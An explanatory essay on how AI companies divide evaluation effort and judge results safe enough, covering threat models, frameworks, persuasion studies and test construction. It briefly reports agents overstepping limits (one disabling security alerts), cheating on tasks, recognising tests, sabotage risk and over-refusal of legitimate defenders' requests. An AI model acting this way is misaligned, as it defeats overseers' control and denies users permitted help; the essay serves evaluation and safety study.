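# How AI companies should divide evaluation effort between building and running tests, and when results count as safe enough

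## What an evaluation programme does and which decisions depend on it

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, which a company runs to inform a decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test for harmful behaviour, such as misleading a user about whether a task is finished. The results help a company decide whether to keep training a model, let its own staff use it, sell it, or add protections first. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that develop the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026), although technology companies have called for independent assessment.

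These decisions rely heavily on tests that can be poor. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than the previous one, it means the new model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. If the tests are bad, even a high score is little evidence that the model is safer.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, the document in which a company reports its tests of a new model. One group of tests concerned biological threats. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the results and argues with them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

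The fear is that somebody will build a new biological or chemical weapon with a model's help. That is too broad to test for, so a company needs a threat model, which is a stated path from a model's ability or behaviour to a specific harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains a short one, in which a moderately resourced team with expert backing gets significant help from a model, makes a weapon and uses it, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. (Anthropic has since revised this part of the policy, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).) Once the path is written down, it is fairly clear that the company should measure how much further a competent team gets with the model than without it.

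Anthropic had expert teams work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages and one about rare earths. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria, not people, so experts can work on them without designing a weapon. The teams had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5.2, and each submitted a report.

Graders then scored the reports. The best one came from a team of bacteriophage experts, but no report in this or earlier rounds scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Anthropic also noted that the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited literature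 of only shallow relevance.

Based on this and other evidence, Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. A rule-out is a conclusion, based on test results, that a model is below that threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with the rule-out but complains that Anthropic never stated what higher number would have changed the answer. The complaint is fair, because the numbers support different conclusions. The estimated time saving nearly doubled from one model to the next, while feasibility stayed low. Both the 15 days and the participants' answers also depend on people's judgements about doing the same task without the model, which they had not done. Somebody at Anthropic had to decide how much each figure should count,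 because the test could not determine that.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The biology exercise measured capability, meaning what a model can do at its best. Much of the work in testing capability is therefore elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out the model's full ability. Weak elicitation produces a low score that makes the model look less capable than it is, which gives false reassurance.

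Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. Anthropic, in its November post, reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of propensity. Its example is a user who asks about the right dose of a drug. The user means no harm, but a wrong answer could cause a lot of it, and the tester wants to know whether the model handled the request well. Counting refusals is a poor way to measure this. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), reports Anthropic's own example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score very well on a refusal count while abandoning a person in crisis.

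Propensity matters more as companies use models as agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests of whether an agent works around an explicit denial, hides an obstacle from the user, takes destructive actions, or does unauthorised things because another agent asked. OpenAI also monitors models during training and in real work inside the company, and gives "auditor" agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour. When an attempt fails, the auditors change the task and try again.

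One reason for this variety is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. In one study, OpenAI found that models that did a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what most people would guess. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were somewhat useful for ranking models, even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

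Safeguards are the protections around a model: classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. Companies test safeguards mostly by attacking them, which is called red-teaming. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's protections. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has also built an automated attacker, and that in October 2026 it met its goal of having the attacker match what all the bounty hunters together could find against its biological-weapons classifiers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company tests its own sandboxes by having its strongest models try to reach the live internet.

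A company needs all three kinds of test because a system can do well on one and still be dangerous. If a model clearly cannot help with a weapon, capability tests are enough to rule out that harm, however the model tends to behave. Once it can help, capability tests are no longer reassuring. Good propensity results then show that the model usually declines, but a determined user will look for the exceptions, which classifiers are meant to catch. A classifier that blocks outsiders' questions about pathogens does not stop an agent from quietly damaging the company's own research.

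Anthropic considers all three together in its treatment of that last danger, sabotage by a model. In version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that the argument for safety could at first rest mainly on what models are unable to do. As that argument gets harder to maintain, the developer would probably need some combination of capability tests, evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage, and restrictions and monitoring inside the company. The *Risk Report* that Anthropic published in August 2026 argues similarly that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) is low, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the rest. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the residual risk.

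### The programme and where it operates in a model's life

An evaluation programme consists of choosing which harms to measure, building tests for them, running the tests, interpreting the results and deciding what to do. An evaluation suite is the set of evaluations that a company uses for one kind of harm.

The early steps of an evaluation programme limit the later ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written largely to meet legal requirements, explains that the company models risks first and uses that work to inform its evaluations. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control over AI systems, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was still at an early stage of working out an approach to harmful manipulation. Even careful tests will reveal little about a harm if the company has not yet worked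 out what to look for.

Interpreting a test's results is a separate job from running the test, and it is easy to skip. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, borrows two questions from journal clubs, where young scientists critique papers: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? In the biology exercise, the graders judged written reports, but Anthropic needed to support a claim about weapons.

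When OpenAI's auditor agents find a kind of misbehaviour that the test suite does not cover, the company checks the finding and adds a fixed test for it, and the sequence begins again.

Companies once did most of their evaluation shortly before launch, but now do it at several points. In a November 2026 account, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It evaluates both the model and the safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next.

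OpenAI counts flagged misbehaviour during training and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

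Evaluation informs the decision to use a model internally. An unreleased model can do damage because the company's researchers give it access to tools, computing power and internal systems. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Anthropic's August report includes a review that takes place before internal deployment.

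The best-known checkpoint comes **before release** and produces system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, covers capabilities, safeguards, honesty, user wellbeing and alignment. A company can also decide at this point not to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

After release, real users do things that testers never thought of. OpenAI counts post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among its sources of evidence. It also removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point, to compare the models in conditions closer to ordinary use.

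### The frameworks that tie results to decisions

Each of the three companies has published a framework that connects what it finds in testing to what it will do.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as first published in 2023, matched levels of capability with required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds regular Risk Reports giving the company's overall judgement of the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, keeps that structure.

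Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023.

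Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and released a third version in September 2025. The framework centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections. Business Standard reports that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming by specialist staff. The company's documentation for the Gemini models contains separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities.

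This process has worked less well as models have come close to the thresholds, although in theory it is a mechanical matter of testing the model, comparing the result with the threshold and acting on it.

### Where the next unit of effort should go, and what result suffices

Anyone in charge of such a programme has to decide where the next unit of effort should go and what result is good enough, and no framework settles either question. New tests and thorough runs of old ones both take money, time and skilled people, usually the same people in the same few weeks before a release. On the second question, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued in 2025 that companies published results that often looked strong, but usually failed to explain why those results meant a model was safe. Mowshowitz made a narrower version of this complaint about the biology exercise more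 than a year later.

AI companies should consider how to divide evaluation effort and when results are safe enough together, rather than leaving the first question to engineers and the second to executives. An episode at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggests why. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model built for long-running tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. The old tests probably did not look for these failures, in which case a stricter pass mark would not have helped.

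Coverage, c, is the chance that at least one test in the suite addresses a given dangerous property. Elicitation strength, e, is the chance that a test, as actually run, reveals a dangerous property it addresses. The programme's detection probability, d, is the chance that the whole programme reveals a dangerous property the model has. In the simplest case, d is c times e. If c and e are both one half, d is one quarter, and three out of four models with a dangerous property get clean results.

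Building new tests mainly raises c, and running tests more thoroughly mainly raises e. Raising either one from 0.5 to 0.8 while the other stays at 0.5 increases d from 0.25 to 0.4, so in this example the better choice is whichever improvement takes less effort. The share of dangerous models that pass falls from 75% to 60%, which is still large. But a clean result from the improved programme is better evidence of safety than a clean result from the old one, even if the scores are identical. A company that bases its release standard on scores alone will treat the two results as the same.

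## Choosing which harms to measure

A company determines much of its coverage when it lists the harms to measure, before anyone writes a test. If it leaves a harm off the list, c for that harm is zero unless a test built for something else happens to catch it. An AI model could go wrong in many ways, and companies test seriously for only a handful, so it matters how they choose which ones to test for.

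### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has an unusually explicit rule for this. Its Preparedness Framework is concerned with "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI makes an ability a "Tracked Category", and tests its major new models for it, if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: somebody can describe a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
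- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the threat model ends in harm of the size just described.
- Net new: the same kind of attacker could not have achieved the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

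Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model speeding up AI research, including research on its own successors). A second tier, the "Research Categories", covers abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these.

Cybersecurity meets the criteria fairly easily. OpenAI worries that a model able to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software would let a single actor hack military or industrial systems, and the damage would be immediate. In 2021, no tool could do this without skilled people. Testers can also measure the ability quite directly, by checking whether an exploit works.

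Later events have mostly supported the choice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two months later, OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped them write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

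The measurability criterion can give a severe harm lower priority because it is hard to test for, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to the Research Categories in 2025, although a nuclear attack would easily meet its definition of severe harm. Part of its reasoning concerns the danger itself, since a would-be bomb maker still needs fissile material and specialised equipment. But OpenAI also points out that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. That is a good reason not to claim to have a test, but it doesn't show that the harm is less likely.

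### The case of persuasion

The first version of the framework also tracked persuasion. Its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, as Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The second version, from April 2025, removed persuasion without making it a Research Category.

OpenAI's stated reason is that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, given its definition of severe harm. The company also believes that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI now handles the rest outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

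Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this removal when the new version appeared. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to provide much of the answer, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

At the time there was little evidence on whether AI could out-persuade expert human persuaders, but there is now a good deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without knowing which, and rated it again. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

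The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. AI moved opinions 6.0 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Then 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap shrank to 4.1 points.

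The gap did close when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half. Under those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. Normally it replied within a second, with nearly 300 words. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, this number predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

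In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, donations rose by 6.6 pence per person with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and by 21.3 pence with AI.

The follow-up matters most for OpenAI's criteria. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

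On this evidence, persuasion probably counts as net new, because that criterion covers cost and scale, and the canvassers charged £140 an hour. It is measurable in a sense, but a company cannot repeat an experiment with thousands of paid participants for every release, and a shift on an opinion scale does not closely track deaths or economic damage. The harm does not look instantaneous, and most of the effect wore off. Nobody has shown how a few points of opinion change would lead to thousands of deaths.

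So OpenAI had a reasonable case for not tracking persuasion, but it is harder to see why persuasion should not be a Research Category, since OpenAI created that tier for harms whose threat models are immature. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts or compounds over repeated conversations, which people do have with these models. Their participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the effect in ordinary life could be considerably smaller. These are research questions that OpenAI's usage rules can't answer, because banning political manipulation does not show the company how good its next model will be at it.

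### How the lists differ

Other organisations list different harms. The table compares the harms in OpenAI's framework with the thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

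| Harm | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Included | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No threshold | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Included | Included |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Included | Only as a source of other risks |
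| Sabotage or loss of control | Research only | Threshold | Exploratory | Included |
| Manipulation | Removed | No threshold | Included | Included |

Everyone includes biological weapons. Most of the other rows differ, and I count at least three reasons for that.

One reason is that the companies differ on how severe a harm must be to count. Anthropic limits its policy to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's threshold is also high, but a cyberattack that killed nobody could meet it through economic damage alone. This probably explains why cyberattacks have their own row for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

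The organisations also divide the same danger differently. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model and which sensitive systems it can reach. OpenAI splits similar worries into several research topics, such as whether a model can undermine its safeguards. If a model reaches High in a tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on protections against misalignment. In effect, OpenAI treats untrustworthiness mainly as something that makes a model's other dangers worse.

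The last reason is the purpose of the document. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and its categories, which include harmful manipulation, are close to the EU's. OpenAI's other list leaves manipulation out, so a reader who sees only one of the two will get the wrong idea of what the company is working on.

### Rare catastrophes or common harms

All of these lists consist mainly of disasters that have not happened. Far more people will encounter a model that responds badly in a conversation about suicide, helps a fraudster write to them, or assesses their job application unfairly.

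OpenAI justifies a high bar by arguing that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that some safeguards have to be ready before a harm has ever occurred. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Neither company claims that common harms are unimportant, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. The usage policy has grown accordingly, and the version in effect since November 12, 2026 has a section on deceptive campaigns of any kind, including commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026).

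People who would rather start with common harms think this ordering neglects those whom AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this case in a 2023 response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the harms are real and present, and that they result from what people and companies do when they deploy AI systems. On this view, talk of hypothetical disasters draws attention away from companies' responsibility for what their products do now.

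Comparing harms by expected deaths is only as reliable as the probability estimates used. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. That is ten expected deaths a year, the same as a flaw in medical advice that reliably kills ten people a year. The company can investigate the deaths caused by the flaw, but the one in a thousand is a guess. If the true chance is one in a hundred, the disaster is ten times as important as the flaw, and if it is one in a million, the disaster hardly matters by this measure.

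I think a better argument for testing for catastrophes before release is that they are too harmful for a company to learn about from experience. A company can learn about many common harms by watching how people use the model, and then correct the model. But this argument has limits, because a suicide can't be remedied for the person or the family, whatever the company learns from it. And discrimination spread thinly over millions of decisions may never produce an incident that anyone notices, so someone has to test for it.

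An evaluator can measure both catastrophic and general harms. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an outside testing company, covers four catastrophic risks (chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five general ones (security, data protection, harmful content, bias, and how people and AI interact). Its November 2026 entry for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google DeepMind model, has scores for cheating on tasks, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative design tricks). Automated tests of this kind cost much less than a 16-hour exercise with virologists, so the scarcity of virologists' time is not a good reason to drop them.

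### What biases the choice

So far I have described the choice as if companies made it on the merits. Other things influence it as well.

Companies tend to measure harms that are easy to score instead of harms that matter more. Anthropic's threshold for automated research in version 3.0 covers any field where sudden progress could threaten international security, and it names energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. Its evaluations covered only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Anthropic was open about this and had another good reason, since faster AI research would bring on all the other dangers sooner. Still, a good result on this threshold provides little evidence about weapons development.

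The same thing happens when testers reuse existing material. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) discusses capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security puzzles to find hidden text. Several groups have tested models on puzzles from one well-known contest, CSAW, but some of its puzzles have little to do with security. One requires finding a route through a maze, which a student can do with a standard search algorithm. A model that solves it raises its "cyber" score without showing any dangerous skill.

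Publicity also affects which harms get measured. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, Leicht argues that striking capability findings crowd out findings about propensity. Journalists and social media users like to hear that a model can do something frightening. A propensity finding is a rate, and a 1% rate makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate, so evaluators get little reward for measuring it carefully. Developers can benefit too, because a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows that the model is capable. They decide which results to feature and how much access outside testers get.

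Leicht reasons from incentives and does not count anything, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. But the launch of GPT-6 Cyber fits his description rather well. OpenAI was selling a hacking tool to security professionals, and the tool's "Critical" danger rating made the headline. However, developers and outside evaluators now publish many propensity results, including OpenAI's work on agents and Gray Swan's tracker. Such results are also much easier to make newsworthy than they were in 2024, after a year in which agents broke rules in real deployments.

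A test labeled "safety" can mostly measure general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with a measure of the models' general capability. Many of the safety scores rose closely with both capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise its safety scores by training a larger model, and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to focus on properties that can be separated from general capability.

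Their models are now very old, and the problem may be smaller for tests of how agents behave. On Gray Swan's test of cheating, two November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 0.8% and 8.0% of runs. I doubt that general ability explains a tenfold gap, although two models are too few to establish much. Anyone choosing a test can repeat Ren's check with current models, which takes little work when the scores already exist. If the scores merely follow general ability, the company has learned almost nothing new from the test. The underlying harm may still be important, but the company has no measure of it yet.

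### From a threat model to something measurable

A company can resist some of these pressures by first identifying the decision it has to make, then choosing what to measure. Gekker and colleagues, who worked at the evaluation company Pattern Labs, set out a four-step method and apply it to a cybersecurity example. In the example, someone must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and fears the system will enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

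First, the evaluators establish how the decision-maker will use the results. In the example, experts will interpret them, and the decision covers only one country for the coming year. The evaluators can therefore skip some tests, such as those for attacks on nuclear plants if the country has none.

Second, they choose a threat model and narrow it to risk scenarios, which add details such as the target and the time available. Here the decision-maker is worried about insiders, meaning developers who already work at the infrastructure companies.

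Third, they ask which abilities would make a critical difference to this attacker. The developers can already program, and they don't need to research the target from outside because they work there. But they lack the skill to carry out an attack, particularly "lateral movement", which means getting from one computer on a network to other, more important ones. The evaluators therefore decide to measure whether the AI system can supply that skill while still being able to run malicious code.

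Fourth, they set a threshold. In the example, the system crosses it if, 10% of the time, it can generate code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server. The evaluators can run the code against the security products that the country's infrastructure companies use. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. They insist that any arguments about where to set it happen while the test is being designed, before anyone has a result to defend.

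The vague fear has become a number that somebody can check. Each step gives a reason for the next until the final 10% figure, which is a working assumption that the threat model doesn't imply. An insider who can try fifty times without being noticed would be dangerous at 2%, while one who gets a single attempt might not be very dangerous at 10%. To choose between the two figures, the evaluators would have to go back to the risk scenario and specify how many attempts the attacker gets.

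The narrowing also reduces coverage. A model that was excellent at helping outsiders break into a network but poor at moving around inside it would pass this test. Gekker and colleagues accept that nobody can write down every threat model in advance, and recommend revising the threat models as the evaluation suite grows.

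## What it takes to build a new evaluation and how long it stays useful

After a company has chosen a harm and a threshold, it still has to build a test. In the example of software developers attacking their own employer's network, somebody has to build a network with servers, install the security products, write down what counts as damage, and find out whether a skilled person could do the task. This takes longer than most people outside the field expect, and the finished test may be useful for only a year or two.

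Anthropic's November 2026 guide to safety evaluations divides the work into designing, running and reporting. Most mistakes that can't be fixed later happen during design.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The builders of an evaluation first have to state what they are measuring and what counts as a pass or a fail. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks this of researchers applying to its $5 million grant programme, and also asks them to cite evidence that what they are measuring matters and to acknowledge gaps in that evidence. A measure has "construct validity" if it tracks what its builders want to know.

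Refusal rates often lack it, as the earlier example of questions about suicide shows. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes a similar problem with BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. Some of Anthropic's models got a bias score of zero because they weren't answering the questions. The score looked like progress until one of BBQ's developers asked whether the models were answering at all.

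A model that refuses too readily also fails legitimate users. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) measured how often this happened in 2,390 real interactions from a college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, but 12.2% were refused outright. That rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for requests about analysing malware, and zero for requests about logs. Words like "exploit" and "payload" made a refusal 2.72 times as likely, even when the student explained that they were defending. This sensitivity to vocabulary would make the model look safer on a test that counts refusals as successes.

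Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Some public tests now do this. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. It rewards models for answering harmless questions as well as for refusing harmful ones.

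Ryan reports that, on biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants a model to help with the legitimate part of a request and leave out the operational details that could do harm. Even together, the two rates can't distinguish such an answer from a reckless one if the grader only checks for refusals, so the builders need experts to describe what a good answer contains.

### Writing the tasks

The format of a question can change what it measures. Batalis gives the example of asking people to name the capital of Laos, first with no options and then with a choice of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first version will pass the second. She argues that in biology, likewise, spotting errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that a model can help someone whose experiment has just failed. Companies still rely heavily on questions with fixed answers. In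 a 2025 count by Epoch AI, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The advantage of these question sets is that anyone can compare the scores across companies and over time.

Single-question tests also miss failures that develop over a conversation. People often get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, and Anthropic warns that a model which handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Conversational tests are harder to build because a fixed script stops making sense once the model gives a reply the writer did not expect. A person or another model has to play the user, and somebody then has to check that the simulated user behaves like a real one.

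Tests of agents need a working environment, with files, tools and messages from colleagues. OpenAI points out that newer models are better at detecting inconsistent replies from a tool, invented data, or an obstacle that seems designed to test them. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next, so companies have to keep rebuilding tests even when the questions are still good.

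Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists and subject experts design the tasks together. The measurement specialists decide how to sample and score the responses, and the subject experts identify realistic risks and appropriate answers. Subject experts are also needed for human baselines, which record how well people do on the same tasks. Without a baseline, it is hard to know whether a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks has reached the level of a student or of a professional.

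### Checking the grader and the tasks

Open-ended tasks need a grader, which is often another AI model. Anthropic says developers should prioritise three steps: validating such graders against human judgement, defining the measure in advance, and reporting uncertainty.

A grader can agree with humans on almost every run and still give a misleading rate for rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of the bad runs but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It agrees with a perfect human judge about 98% of the time. But the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9%, which is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged runs are good. For rare behaviour, the builders need to measure the grader's false alarm rate separately, which requires people to read many transcripts in which nothing went wrong.

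Programming tests have this problem too, even though a computer can run the code to check whether it works. The original version of SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 problems taken from real reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model reads the description of a fault and writes a fix, and automated checks decide whether the fix is correct. People later found that many of the problems lacked necessary information or were otherwise unsolvable, according to *The Evals Gap* (2024) by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for developers and governments. Apollo noted that people had been using the scores as a rough guide to whether a model could speed up AI research.

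In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of the problems. It rejected 68% of them and chose 500 of the rest as a cleaner set, SWE-bench Verified. This took a lot of work by the field's standards, but it still left faulty problems in the set. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 Verified problems that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Some checks required details that the description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Others tested for features that nobody had asked for.

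That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model working only from the descriptions would have struggled to get far above 84%, and the best published scores were then around 81%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Nobody could correct for both this and the faulty problems, which lower scores. OpenAI stopped using the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but in July it published an audit of that test's faults.

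In a test of dangerous capability, a check that rejects correct solutions is probably the worse fault. It lowers e, the chance that the test reveals an ability the model has, and people have little reason to investigate a low score because it looks like good news.

Builders try to keep tasks out of training data by adding a unique string of characters that lets developers filter out the files, or by not publishing the tasks. Keeping tasks private works better against leaks, but fewer people can then find the errors. Outside researchers could see that SWE-bench was faulty because they could read the problems.

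### What construction costs

Apollo wrote in November 2024 that building a single high-quality evaluation suite could take a small research team several months of full-time work. It estimated that running evaluations was often only a small part of the total effort, for example 10%. It called the shortage of tests good enough to support rigorous safety claims the "evals gap", and described existing tests as spot checks of the subjects they cover.

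That last number is only a rough guide. Apollo offered it as an illustration, based on its own experience, in an article calling for more money to build evaluations, which is part of Apollo's work. It also dates from when most test runs were short, and long agent runs have since become a large expense of their own. The estimate of several months has probably held up better, because the slow parts are hiring experts and fixing broken tasks.

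Some materials are expensive too. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that somebody had asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would require buying information about such flaws on the exploit market. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him. The flaws for twenty tasks would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. A flaw also quickly loses its value for testing, because once the software's maker learns of it and publishes a fix, the answer can end up in training data.

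One AI company told Canal that its model could simply search the open internet for new flaws. That would be cheaper, and models like GPT-6 Cyber clearly can find unknown flaws. But it would mean using a hacking model on other people's systems, and a test made of flaws that today's model can find will not be very hard for the next one.

### How long a test lasts

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. This can happen well below 100% if some problems are faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33% of that test when it came out in August 2024, and OpenAI abandoned it 18 months later.

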